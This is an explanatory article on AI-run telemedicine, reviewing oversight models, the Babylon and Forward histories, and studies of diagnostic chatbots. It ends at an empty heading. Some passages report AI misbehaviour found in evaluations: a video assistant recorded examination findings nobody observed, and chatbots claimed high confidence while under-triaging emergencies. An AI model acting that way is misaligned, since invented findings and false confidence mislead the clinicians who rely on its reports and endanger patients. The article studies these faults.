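# AI telemedicine: remote care without a human clinician in the loop

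## What telemedicine is and what changes when no clinician takes part

Telemedicine is medical care that a licensed clinician gives at a distance, by video, by telephone or in writing. Before 2020 it made up a small percentage of medical visits in the United States. Telemedicine visits rose by more than 2,000 percent in the first six months of the COVID-19 emergency, according to *The Appropriate Use of Telemedicine Technologies in the Practice of Medicine* (2022), a model policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), whose member boards license and discipline American doctors.

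The World Health Organization's *Consolidated telemedicine implementation guide* (2022), a handbook for health ministries, describes three main forms of telemedicine. In a live consultation, the patient and clinician talk in real time. In a store-and-forward exchange, the patient or a local health worker sends a photograph, scan or written description, and a clinician, often a specialist, answers later. This is common in dermatology and radiology. In remote monitoring, a device in the patient's home, such as a blood pressure cuff, sends readings to a health worker, who intervenes when they fall outside a set range.

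All three forms involve a remote health professional, and the official definitions require one. The FSMB defines telemedicine as medical practice between "a licensee in one location and a patient in another location".

Two newer terms do not guarantee that a clinician takes part. In digital-first care, the patient's first contact is an app or a website, whether or not a clinician follows. In automated care, software makes the clinical decision in the individual case, and no clinician approves it before it takes effect. A digital-first service can still have a doctor make every important decision, and several companies have described such services as autonomous. Under a strict reading, the official definitions of telemedicine exclude fully automated care, though patients may notice little difference, since in both cases they type into a phone and a prescription is sent to the pharmacy.

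### What the clinician does in a remote visit

The FSMB policy is a template for the states and has no legal force, but it gives a fairly full account of a remote clinician's duties. Individual state boards use much the same wording. The North Carolina Medical Board tells its licensees that telemedicine is not appropriate where they cannot meet the in-person standard of care (the level of care the law expects of a reasonable clinician in the same circumstances).

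| Function | What the clinician does | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and location | Confirms who and where the patient is; gives a name and credentials in return | Check documents, faces and phone location; it has no credentials to give |
| History | Asks questions and follows up on the answers | Ask, and follow up |
| Examination | Uses images, video or home devices; sends the patient for tests or an in-person visit | Interpret images and readings; recommend tests |
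| Decision | Settles on a likely cause and a plan, or judges the case unfit for remote care | Produce a likely cause and a plan, with varying accuracy |
| Prescription | Weighs need and safety, then signs | Check and draft; it cannot be the prescriber of record |
| Safety-netting | Says which changes to watch for and where to seek help | Give the advice and send reminders |
| Record | Documents the visit | Write the record automatically |
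| Answering for the result | Faces the patient, the licensing board and the courts | Nothing |

Most rows of the table describe tasks, and software can attempt nearly all of them, but it cannot currently hold certain legal positions. It has no licence that a board could revoke. It cannot be the prescriber of record, the licensed clinician whose name and identifier appear on a prescription. It also cannot enter the physician-patient relationship as the FSMB describes it. That relationship clearly exists once a physician agrees to diagnose and treat the patient and the patient agrees to be treated. Under the same FSMB policy, there is no proper relationship where the patient may not know who the physician is.

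Safety-netting also has a legal side. The American Telemedicine Association's *FSMB Model One Pager* (2022) quotes the medical boards' rule that physicians need a standing plan for emergencies and complications and are responsible for referring the patient onward. A chatbot can tell a patient to go to an emergency department, but the duty to plan for emergencies in advance falls on a person.

The policy rejects diagnosis or prescribing based solely on static online questionnaires, because taking a history often requires follow-up questions that depend on earlier answers. A conversational program can ask those questions, but it still would not meet the policy's requirement that a physician evaluate each prescription. Utah is piloting automated prescribing partly to find out what happens when a state relaxes rules of that kind.

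### Degrees of human involvement

Suppose a patient asks an app for another 90 days' supply of lisinopril, a common blood pressure tablet. The app asks about dizziness, swelling, pregnancy, recent blood pressure readings and other medicines. It finds no reason to refuse, but it misses that the patient's last kidney test was three years ago. What happens next depends on where in the process the service has placed its clinicians.

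- **Clinician in the loop.** The request waits in a queue. A doctor opens it, notices the old kidney test and orders a new one before approving anything. The pharmacy receives nothing until the doctor has decided.
- **Review after the fact.** The app sends the renewal to the pharmacy at once, and a doctor reads every case the next morning. The doctor can still telephone the patient or cancel the remaining supply, but the patient may already have the tablets.
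- **Sampled review.** The renewal goes out at once and a doctor reads, say, one case in twenty. Nobody will probably ever read this one. If the doctor finds the same oversight in another patient's file, the company can correct the software for later patients.
- **None.** The renewal goes out and no clinician looks at it unless the patient complains or comes to harm.

In all four cases, a pharmacist dispenses the tablets and may query the prescription but does not decide whether to renew it. Under the definition above, the first of these cases to count as automated care is the one with review after the fact, because the decision has already taken effect by then.

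Escalation, the transfer of a case from the software to a human clinician, is separate from review of the software's decisions. A service may pass every difficult request to a doctor but have nobody check those its software classified as easy, which would include the request from the patient with the old kidney test. An offer to "talk to a doctor at any time" therefore doesn't mean that a clinician reviews the decisions.

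People disagree about how much human review a decision needs. *Balancing Innovation and Control*, a 2025 article on the European Union's AI Act, concedes that human oversight of every output is not always practical or necessary, and proposes matching the amount of oversight to the possible harm. It lists diagnosis, triage (judging how urgent a case is) and treatment among the high-stakes uses that call for a human in the loop. A repeat prescription for blood pressure tablets is hard to place in this scheme because it is a treatment decision, but also one of the more routine ones in medicine.

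### From symptom checkers to language models

The older kind of automated advice is the rule-based symptom checker. Clinicians write the questions and branches in advance. For example, if the patient reports crushing chest pain and sweating, the program displays advice to call an ambulance. Anyone can trace how the program reached its advice, and the same answers always lead to the same result. The program works poorly for complaints its designers did not foresee.

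Babylon Health, a London company, built a more elaborate program that also relied on medical knowledge entered by hand. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a graph in which medical experts linked diseases to symptoms and risk factors. The probabilities came from epidemiological data where available and otherwise from the experts' estimates. The program used the symptoms a user entered to calculate how likely each disease was and to choose the most informative next question.

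To judge urgency, it compared six actions, from calling an ambulance to self-care. For each action, it multiplied each disease's probability by the harm the patient would suffer with that disease under that action, then added up the results. It recommended the action with the lowest expected harm, after applying a penalty for excessive caution. "Red-flag" rules fixed the action for certain dangerous combinations of symptoms, whatever their cause.

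A large language model, by contrast, is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which word or fragment of a word comes next. Developers train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It composes each reply piece by piece, and nobody writes its questions beforehand. A patient can describe a problem in ordinary words, out of order and with irrelevant detail, and the model can usually respond to what the patient meant.

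The same freedom makes hallucination possible, a fault that a fixed questionnaire does not have. Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, describe it as plausible but unsupported content, and write that having the model look up clinical guidelines before it answers reduces the problem without removing it. They are more worried by "agentic" systems, which carry out steps such as scheduling or reconciling a patient's medicines, and they want a human to authorise any action with clinical consequences. It is also much harder to see why a language model gave a particular answer. By contrast, Babylon's chief scientist told Undark, in *Medical Advice From a Bot*, that his team was able to "look under the hood" of its graph.

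### Babylon and Forward

Babylon's best-known service, GP at Hand, was a National Health Service practice of general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors). Patients joined through an app, used a chatbot to check symptoms and saw human GPs, mostly by video. The Independent's *Firm behind NHS GP at Hand service places two divisions into administration* reports that in August 2021 the practice became the first in Britain with more than 100,000 patients, and that critics objected to how young and healthy its patients were. In this digital-first model, the chatbot advised users directly on where to seek help, but doctors treated them.

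In June 2018 Babylon announced that its software could diagnose common conditions as well as human doctors. It based this claim on the study by Razzaki and colleagues, which used 100 written cases and seven doctors, each of whom saw between 47 and 78 of the cases. The software's list of possible conditions included the right one in 80.0% of cases, compared with an average of 83.9% for the doctors. An independent judge rated the software's urgency advice safe in 97.0% of cases and the doctors' advice safe in 93.1%. Opinions of the software's diagnostic lists varied more. One of Babylon's own GPs found 52% of them acceptable, while the share for individual doctors ranged from 77% to 94%.

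The set-up favoured the software. Every case came from the software's list of conditions, which left out skin, pregnancy-related and childhood conditions, and the doctors had to choose their diagnoses from that list. GPs, some of them Babylon employees, played the patients, so the test never included a frightened layperson's account of symptoms.

Babylon also publicised a score of 81% on questions of the kind that trainee GPs face. The paper reports 13 of 15 correct on one set and 27 of 36 on another, counting an answer as correct if it was among the top three suggestions. The two percentages average about 81. The paper adds that the result does not show that the chatbot could pass the full examination, and according to a footnote, the chatbot does not provide a diagnosis.

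Britain's professional body for family doctors insisted that no app could do the work of a trained professional (Jackson, 2018, *'High-performing' cyberdoc puts British GPs on defensive*). That autumn, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, a letter to The Lancet by Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018), raised a more specific objection. It found no convincing evidence that Babylon's system could outperform doctors "in any realistic situation", and warned that it might do significantly worse, as quoted in Digital Health's *Review says Babylon's AI claims lack 'convincing evidence'* (2018). Babylon replied that it had never meant to claim superiority in natural settings and had itself called for larger studies. Babylon's own paper supports that reply but not the publicity, and the critics seem to have had the stronger case.

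The company failed for financial reasons. Fierce Healthcare's *Once a 'unicorn,' Babylon Health sells UK business to eMed* reports that it listed on the stock market in October 2021 through a $4.2 billion deal, lost $221 million in 2022, and filed to liquidate two American subsidiaries on 9 August 2023 after a rescue by the firm MindMaze failed. At the end of that month, its British holding company went into administration, a form of insolvency, and the American firm eMed bought most of what remained. Sifted's *Babylon finds buyer for its UK business* (2023) reported that the deal did not include GP at Hand; the campaign site NHS For Sale's *Babylon Health* records its sale to eMed in September.

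Powell (2026), in *Can the NHS crisis be solved by partnering with tech start-ups?*, attributes the failure of the NHS partnership to a strategy of very fast growth that suited investors better than a public health service. She also describes a doctor's 2019 test in which the chatbot listed osteoporosis among the most likely causes of a 66-year-old woman's painful breast lump. A single test can reveal a fault but not how common it is. None of these accounts attributes the insolvency to clinical errors.

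Adrian Aoun, founder of the American clinic chain Forward, went further and called its CarePods "the autonomous doctor's office" in Axios' *New AI-powered doctor's office allows patients to draw blood, take vitals* (2023). Forward raised $100 million in November 2023 for the pods, eight-foot cubes for shopping centres and gyms in which patients scanned themselves and drew their own blood. The same article notes that doctors elsewhere reviewed the results. Oreskovic (2023), in *Former Googler Adrian Aoun raises $100 million for walk-in AI healthcare pods*, describes the pod as a tool for diagnostics, not treatment. Mondaq's *Forward Health Takes Another Step in the Health Tech Industry* reports that Forward's doctors wrote the prescriptions, so a clinician was in the loop for that step.

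Forward closed in November 2024. It had planned to launch 3,200 CarePods within a year but launched five, according to Business Insider's *Inside Forward's failed attempt to revolutionize the doctor's office with AI* (2024), which is based on interviews with eleven former employees. Some of them said that the pods cost over $1 million each to build, that patients got stuck inside, and that blood draws routinely failed. Fierce Healthcare's *Forward founder says he's launching new venture* reports that Aoun blamed a harsh investment market, which is compatible with the employees' accounts. Many patients wrote online that they could not get their medical records or refills.

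Clinicians still took part in treatment decisions at both companies, so the failures don't show whether automated care works. They are better evidence about costs and about how loosely companies use the word "autonomous".

### The next step, or a different activity

Aoun argued for automation because clinicians are scarce. "You're never going to scale doctors and nurses to the whole planet," he told Axios. He proposed moving their tasks into hardware and software a few at a time. On this view, telemedicine has already removed the shared room and the physical examination, and software can take over the clinician's remaining tasks as it proves able to do them.

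Care without a clinician in the loop has limited precedents. *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care*, an August 2026 paper, cites fixed-protocol programs for depression and opioid addiction that a clinician prescribes but patients then use largely without clinical monitoring. The paper recommends keeping open-ended conversational systems within a clinician-managed relationship, at least in the near term.

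The opposing view is that telemedicine changed how patients and clinicians communicate but left clinicians making the decisions. da Costa, Pedrotti and Accorsi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Telemedicine*, argue that clinicians must keep the final decision because algorithms lack intention, accountability and ethical judgment. They imagine a 62-year-old woman with diabetes and chest discomfort whom software rates as low risk. A hurried physician accepts the rating, and hours later the patient is in hospital with a heart attack. The example also counts against their view, since a physician was in the loop and did not help her.

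*Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, an editorial also from August 2026, bases its argument on evidence instead. It argues that current studies may support supervised use in selected workflows but do not justify autonomous prescribing, partly because treating someone with a medicine also involves monitoring, adjusting and stopping it.

Good enough trials could in principle answer the editorial's objection, at least for some medicines, but no accuracy figure would answer da Costa and colleagues' objection that nobody with moral agency made the decision. A defender of automation can reply that a company or a named doctor could accept responsibility for the software's decisions in advance. That would give the patient someone to hold to account, but still no clinician would have considered that patient's case.

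## Taking a history and reaching a diagnosis without a clinician

An automated consultation follows roughly the order of a doctor's visit. The patient describes a complaint, and the software asks follow-up questions and may analyze a photograph or live video. It then produces a plan and a ranked list of possible diagnoses, which doctors call a differential diagnosis. Researchers have tested software on all of these steps, with both actors and real patients. The real patients in the studies below all saw a human clinician afterwards or were preparing to see one, so none of the studies tested fully automated care.

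### The opening complaint and the follow-up questions

A patient's first complaint may be incomplete, or may not be the real reason for the visit. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google chatbot called AMIE on patients who had already booked urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. In conversation, two of them turned out to want to discuss something other than the complaint on their chart, one a pregnancy-related concern and the other a mental health problem. AMIE also summarises the patient's account before it gives an assessment, and invites the patient to correct the summary.

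Follow-up questions are harder. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented patient, Wendi, whose lips have swollen overnight. She suspects an allergy. When asked what medicines she takes, she says "a blood pressure pill" and names it only if asked directly. The name could settle the diagnosis, because one common family of blood pressure tablets, which includes lisinopril, can cause this kind of swelling. An experienced clinician would want to know the name at once, but software that has already diagnosed an allergy may never ask for it.

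Liévin and colleagues describe premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis too early, as the most common source of diagnostic error in clinical practice and equally prevalent in AI systems. To reduce it, they trained a Google model on simulated consultations, some with deliberately difficult patients, rewarding accurate diagnosis, thorough questioning and safe behaviour. With difficult patients, the share of cases in which its diagnosis scored at least four out of five rose from 81.0% to 88.0%. The rate of missed red flags fell by 31%. Another language model played the patients, so the gains may be smaller with real people. The results still suggest that a model can have the necessary medical knowledge but be poor at asking questions.

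A general-purpose model may ask almost no questions before giving a diagnosis. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) compared GPT-5, given only a basic prompt, with a purpose-built medical agent on 254 synthetic cases. GPT-5 mostly answered straight after the opening description, averaging 0.66 exchanges per case, while the agent averaged 11.85. GPT-5 still reached the right diagnosis in 86.6% of cases, against 91.3% for the agent, perhaps because the opening descriptions of invented cases already contain most of the clues. The gap was wider on treatment, at 37.6% against 54.5%. The extra questions may have helped there, since safe treatment depends on allergies, other illnesses and current medicines, which patients often don't mention unless asked. But the two systems also differed in other ways, which could explain some of the gap.

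A remote clinician who sees a patient after the software has taken a history hears the story a second time. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, studied a virtual urgent care clinic that the Los Angeles hospital group Cedars-Sinai runs with the company K Health. The clinic's software asks each patient about 25 questions in five minutes, and then a doctor sees the patient by video. Some patients changed their account for the doctor. For example, they mentioned a recent COVID-19 infection for the first time or contradicted what they had typed about breathlessness. The doctors handled these changes better than the software, which had made its recommendations before the new information came out. Software could also go over the history again, but its designers would have to build that in.

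### Examination by camera

In a text chat, the software receives only what the patient thinks to type. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with chronic lung disease who is critically short of breath but never mentions it. A clinician on a video call would easily see the laboured breathing.

Google's AI co-clinician holds a spoken conversation with the patient over live video. One component, the Talker, speaks with the patient and monitors the video. A second, the Clinical Planner, works in the background, tracking the symptoms and the diagnoses still under consideration and directing the Talker to the next question or examination. When its developers removed the Planner, scores fell in every category.

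The researchers ran 120 simulated consultations between October 2025 and February 2026, 30 in each of four arms: AI co-clinician, the same system without its Planner, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, and a pool of three primary care physicians. Ten resident physicians (doctors still in specialist training) played the patients in 20 scenarios where sight or sound mattered to the diagnosis. After each consultation, the resident playing the patient scored it on a general questionnaire and on a checklist written for that case.

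| Measure | Physicians | AI co-clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis (questionnaire) | 84.17% | 73.33% |
| Management plan (questionnaire) | 90.00% | 81.67% |
| Physical examination (checklist) | 73.19% | 51.47% |
| Red flags (checklist) | 86.67% | 66.67% |
| Treatment steps (checklist) | 88.33% | 69.17% |

The researchers converted the actors' quality ratings, given on a scale of 1 to 5, into percentages, so the questionnaire figure of 73.33% does not mean that the AI diagnosed 73% of the patients correctly. If the lowest rating counts as 0%, as the figures imply, the physicians averaged about 4.4 out of 5 for differential diagnosis and the AI about 3.9. For management plans, the physicians averaged about 4.6 and the AI about 4.3.

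On the same questionnaire, the AI was furthest behind in perceived empathy, confirming what the patient knew and understood, and asking about past medical history and other symptoms. The actors knew when they were dealing with a human doctor, which may have affected their ratings, especially for empathy. When two actors played the same scenario, they agreed only moderately on how to rank the participants for empathy, but more closely on past medical history. The gap in past medical history is therefore better established than the gap in empathy, and probably more dangerous.

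The differences were larger on the checklists. Across the 20 scenarios and seven areas of performance, physicians scored higher in 72 of 140 comparisons, the AI scored higher in 19, and they tied in 49. The AI matched the physicians mainly on urgency ratings. GPT-Realtime did much worse than either, scoring 20% for red flags, although it could not process continuous video and had to request still frames.

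AI co-clinician still did some impressive things. It noticed that a patient using an inhaler had not shaken the canister and was holding it too far from the mouth, and it coached the patient on better technique. In another scenario, it asked the patient to press below the right ribs while breathing in, a test doctors normally do with their own hand. The patient's breath caught, which suggests an inflamed gallbladder. But it also told a patient to "follow my finger" although it has no finger, and it did not properly ask about self-harm in a depression scenario.

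More seriously, the AI sometimes reported findings nobody had observed. When an actor playing a patient with pancreatitis pointed to the navel, it interpreted the pain as higher up and inferred rebound tenderness (pain on releasing pressure) without checking for it. Shah and colleagues call this "contextual completion" and attribute it to the way language models predict what usually comes next. A case that looks like pancreatitis usually includes a tender abdomen. A doctor who later read only the written note could not tell an invented finding from a real one.

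Neither the software nor a remote clinician can feel a rigid abdomen, or listen to the lungs through an ordinary video call. A patient with suspected unstable angina, a form of chest pain that can precede a heart attack, needs a heart tracing and blood tests. In that scenario, the AI insisted on an emergency department visit but would not specify which tests should follow. Patients can examine themselves, but this has limits. The actors in this study were doctors and knew where to press, which a frightened patient at home may not know.

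### The list of possible diagnoses

Brodeur and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on diagnosis with real patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults completed a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before their appointment. A physician watched each conversation live through a shared screen, with instructions to stop it if anyone was at risk of harm, if the AI distressed the patient, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Afterwards the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

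Supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations but stepped in during three. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency. In another, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and in the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. An unsupervised service would have to handle the first two correctly on its own. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%.

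Eight weeks after the appointments, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the medical records of the 98 patients who had attended and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's first seven candidates included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 cases (90%). The diagnosis was among the first three in 73 cases and ranked first in 55 (56%). The 90% figure is the relevant one for a doctor who can sort through the list before an appointment. A service that treats patients straight away would most likely act on the top candidate, so the 56% figure is more informative there.

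The final diagnosis is also an imperfect standard for judging AMIE's accuracy. No test had confirmed it for 52 of the 98 patients, so the researchers relied on a clinician's judgement. The clinicians were supposed to receive AMIE's transcript, including its list, before seeing these patients, though in 16 of 60 surveys they reported having had no chance to read it. AMIE may therefore have influenced some of the diagnoses used to assess it. Its accuracy was somewhat higher in the cases without a confirming test, but the difference was not statistically significant.

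Blinded evaluators also compared AMIE's lists of diagnoses and its plans with the clinicians'. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could read AMIE's transcript, read the full record and examine the patient, while AMIE had only the chat. AMIE's lists tended to be longer, which is reasonable when it cannot examine the patient, but each unlikely diagnosis can lead to another test.

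AMIE's confidence in its diagnoses rose as the conversations went on, but higher confidence was not associated with better accuracy. This is a problem for any service that plans to involve a human only when the software's confidence is low.

Brodeur and colleagues do not claim that AMIE is ready to work alone. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers want further studies without that screening to learn which situations might suit autonomous assessment. Shah and colleagues are similarly cautious and expect such systems to be useful in the near term under a clinician's supervision. Both teams had some reason to claim more, since Google's parent company funded their studies.

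### Plans, agreement and correctness

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, a preprint by Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues (2025), compared software from the company Doctronic with clinicians in 500 consecutive urgent care encounters from the first week of March 2025. All eight authors belong to Doctronic's research group. Each patient had a text conversation with the software, then saw a clinician by video. The software's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans aligned in 99.2%.

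These figures measure agreement, and the conditions made agreement likely. The clinicians received the software's notes before they met the patient. A clinician who has just read a diagnosis of acute sinusitis is more likely to make the same diagnosis, so some of the matches may not reflect independent judgments. Another language model, GPT-4, then judged whether the diagnoses and plans matched.

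Agreement would not establish correctness even if the clinician and the software had worked independently. Suppose that clinicians are right about 90 patients in 100 and that the software gives the same diagnosis in 81 cases. If all ten of the clinicians' errors are among those 81, the software is right about only 71 patients, because it makes the same errors. If all ten are among the 19 mismatches, and the software diagnoses those ten patients correctly, it is right about 91. An 81% match rate is therefore consistent with software that is much less accurate than the clinicians or slightly more accurate.

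Hayat and colleagues had a physician review the mismatched cases, which they count as 97, although an 81% match rate across 500 cases would leave 95. The reviewer preferred the software's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in nine. In 36 cases the two diagnoses were the same, and GPT-4 had wrongly classed them as different. In the other 17 the reviewer could not tell which was better, although the paper's abstract counts these as equivalent. The reviewer could usually recognise the software's notes by their style, which weakens the 35-to-nine result. The review also left out the matched cases, so it could not detect any error that the software and the clinician shared.

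The plans could match more often than the diagnoses for several reasons. A clinician and the software could word a diagnosis differently but recommend the same care, as when a clinician wrote "viral infection" and the software wrote "viral pharyngitis" (a sore throat caused by a virus). Some clinicians recorded a symptom instead of a diagnosis and still treated it appropriately. Different illnesses also often call for the same treatment. The most common conditions in the sample were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis, and clinicians advise many patients with infections like these to rest, take something for the symptoms and come back if they get worse. Mistaking one of these illnesses for another may therefore do no harm.

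Other errors matter more. In one of the cases the reviewer could not settle, the candidates were contact dermatitis, a skin reaction that antibiotics don't help, and mild cellulitis, a bacterial infection that usually needs them.

The definition of a match also has a large effect. A match required only that GPT-4 judge the two plans consistent and safe, allowing for minor differences. In the Cedars-Sinai study, Zeltzer and colleagues required the same diagnosis group, the same medicine at the same dose, the same types of laboratory test and the same referrals. By that standard, the software and the doctors agreed in only 56.8% of 461 visits. K Health's software is a different system, built from machine-learning models trained on patient records, with added rules, but the definitions probably explain much of the gap between 56.8% and 99.2%.

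Zeltzer and colleagues also had experienced physicians grade the software's recommendations and the doctors' decisions in all the visits where the two differed and a sample of those where they agreed. With weighting for the sampling, the physicians rated 77.1% of the software's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67.1% of the doctors' decisions. They judged 2.8% of the software's recommendations and 4.6% of the doctors' decisions to be potentially harmful. In 5% of visits, the software and the doctor received the same low grade, either inadequate or potentially harmful, so matching the doctor's decision does not reliably show that a recommendation is good.

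The reasons for the grades are more informative than the totals. The doctors lost marks mostly for leaving out tests, such as a urine culture for a patient with repeated infections, or for departing from guidelines, such as by prescribing antibiotics for a virus. The software lost marks for sending young, healthy patients with COVID-19 to an emergency department, and for diagnoses that the video visit contradicted. On video, doctors could see signs that the typed answers had not conveyed, such as a burst blood vessel in an eye or thrush in a mouth. The software also overlooked a history of heart failure in a patient who coughed at night and was breathless lying down.

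This is a stronger design than Doctronic's, but it also has problems. The graders knew which recommendations came from the software, and they worked from transcripts without the video. K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the grading. The sample covered only types of complaint on which the software had previously done well. Most importantly, the software withheld its full recommendations when it had low confidence about whether a patient needed emergency care. The researchers excluded these visits, which made up 133 of the 639 with complete records, or about one in five. The 77.1% therefore covers only cases in which the software's confidence was fairly high. A doctor saw every patient in the study, but a service without doctors would need somewhere to send that fifth of its patients.

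### Members of the public using chatbots

The Cedars-Sinai and Doctronic systems lead patients through a consultation, but many people bring a medical problem to a general chatbot and decide for themselves what to tell it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of use in a preregistered randomised study at Oxford. The language models did well on medical scenarios when they worked alone, but people who used them for help did not do well.

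One explanation is that members of the public have to choose what to type, and then pick out the right advice from a reply that may mention several possibilities. Either step can go wrong even when the model could answer correctly given the relevant facts. When researchers give a model a written case, somebody has already chosen those facts and set them out clearly.

Better scores on prepared cases would not address this finding, even if they came from newer models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), for example, compared a medical system called Doctorina with physicians and recent general models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. It used 150 standardised cases, so its results are better evidence of what the models can do with a case than of what a worried person would manage to tell them.

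Fully automated care might remove part of the difficulty, because patients don't have to interpret a list of possibilities if the software chooses the questions and the treatment. They still have to describe their symptoms, though, and may not notice when the treatment is wrong. Citing earlier research, Brodeur and colleagues warn against relying on patients to catch the software's mistakes.

Patients' opinions of a chatbot are also weak evidence of how good the consultation was. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 802 adults who used Google's health app to prepare for a medical visit to one of two chatbots running on the same model. One led them through set steps, and the other had minimal instructions. In a survey after the conversation, participants reported feeling prepared in 73.8%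 of responses from the first group and 57.0% from the second. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the conversations also found the structured chatbot's preparation more comprehensive. However, the patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with the clinicians' ratings.

About 42% of the 866 conversations in that study ended before the patient had prepared everything they had set out to. A patient who abandons a list of questions for their doctor loses little, but in an automated consultation, the same patient might close the app before the software had asked about chest pain, and no clinician would be there to notice.

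### What each kind of patient leaves untested

Most of the evidence comparing doctors and AI comes from simulated cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 article in Nature Medicine, lists such comparisons in its supplement, which cautions that most of them rely on simulated cases and do not establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care. Simulated cases have a great advantage, though, because researchers know the right answer. Researchers can also include dangerous conditions without putting anyone at risk.

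But actors are not ill or afraid. In both the co-clinician study and Babylon's 2018 test, doctors played the patients, and they could follow instructions precisely and had the vocabulary to describe symptoms. Real patients gave AMIE lower ratings for empathy and for handling their concerns than actors had in earlier tests. Shah and colleagues also point out that they included no patients whose symptoms would have gone away on their own. Such patients are common in primary care, and a system that finds a disease in each of them would cause much needless testing.

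Hayat and colleagues and Zeltzer and colleagues used records from real patients who described their illness in their own words, but a clinician made the final decision in every case. If the software recommended one medicine and the doctor prescribed another, the record cannot be used to tell how the patient would have fared on the first. Zeltzer and colleagues had no information on what happened to patients after the visit, and Hayat and colleagues compared written notes rather than patients' recoveries. Both studies also left out incomplete records. Some were incomplete because of technical faults, but leaving them out would also have excluded any patients who gave up halfway.

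The Boston clinic study came closest to ordinary use, but its patients were the most heavily selected. Triage staff had already judged that none of them needed emergency care. The study excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints, and it required English and a laptop or desktop computer. Over half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60, while only 39% of the participants gave their age as 50 or above. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching. Nobody in the study needed AMIE to send them to an emergency department, so it remains unknown whether it would have done so reliably with real patients. An automated service open to the public has no triage staff to screen patients first, so its software would have to identify emergencies itself.

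## Judging urgency and handing the patient to a human

In an automated service, the software also decides which patients a human clinician will see. If it fails to refer a patient who needs a clinician, clinicians may never learn of the mistake unless the service reviews its decisions afterwards.

The patient who wants another 90 days' supply of lisinopril might mention in passing that her lips felt swollen that morning. Lisinopril can cause swelling that spreads to the throat and blocks breathing. The software should stop the renewal and get her to a human quickly, which requires it to recognise that her remark matters and someone to be available to receive her.

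### What triggers a handover

Red-flag symptoms are the easiest trigger to specify. Developers can list combinations such as chest pain with sweating, or swollen lips in someone who takes lisinopril, and fix the response in advance, as Babylon did. A fixed rule works every time if the developers thought of the symptom and the patient reports it. A language model can recognise danger in descriptions that nobody anticipated, but it may wrongly attribute the symptoms to a harmless cause.

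Conflicting information is another trigger. A patient may say she takes nothing else while her pharmacy record shows potassium tablets, which can be dangerous alongside lisinopril. Software can check for such conflicts every time. Missing information is harder to detect, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 language models patients' accounts in stages. At each stage the right response was to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a routine visit or recommend urgent care. When the models should have asked for more information, they did so only 19.0% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. Most often they recommended a routine visit instead, and a premature answer like that can end the conversation before the patient mentions a symptom such as swollen lips. Another language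 model classified the replies, and the cases were tidier than real messages, but the weakness is large enough to take seriously.

To catch complex cases, developers might have the software hand over any patient who takes more than a set number of medicines, or any case in which its confidence falls below a set level. Unlike a medicine count, the software's confidence is not a dependable trigger. In the Boston clinic study, AMIE's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that the chatbots rated their own confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including every emergency they under-triaged, so a low-confidence trigger would have caught none of those errors.

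Some developers use separate software to decide whether to hand the patient to a human. Hippocratic AI, whose voice agents telephone patients, uses more than thirty models to supervise the one that talks, and some of them make this decision. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors in escalating to a human fell from 7.4% with the main model alone to 0.07% with the full system. The company did this audit itself, and the single figure does not separate missed escalations from unnecessary ones. Still, using a second model only to detect danger seems sensible, since the first must also hold a conversation.

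A pharmacist can question a prescription only after the software has issued it. A pharmacist who notices that another doctor has prescribed a similar drug would normally telephone the prescriber. An automated service therefore needs a clinician to take that call, with the authority to change or cancel the prescription. If the pharmacist can reach only the software, no human reviews the decision. The pharmacist also can't catch every error, because a prescription for lisinopril looks the same whether or not the patient mentioned swollen lips.

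A patient's request for a human is easy to recognise, and a service can honour it without judging whether it is justified. But it is a weak safeguard, because patients whom the software has wrongly reassured have the least reason to ask.

### The ChatGPT Health test

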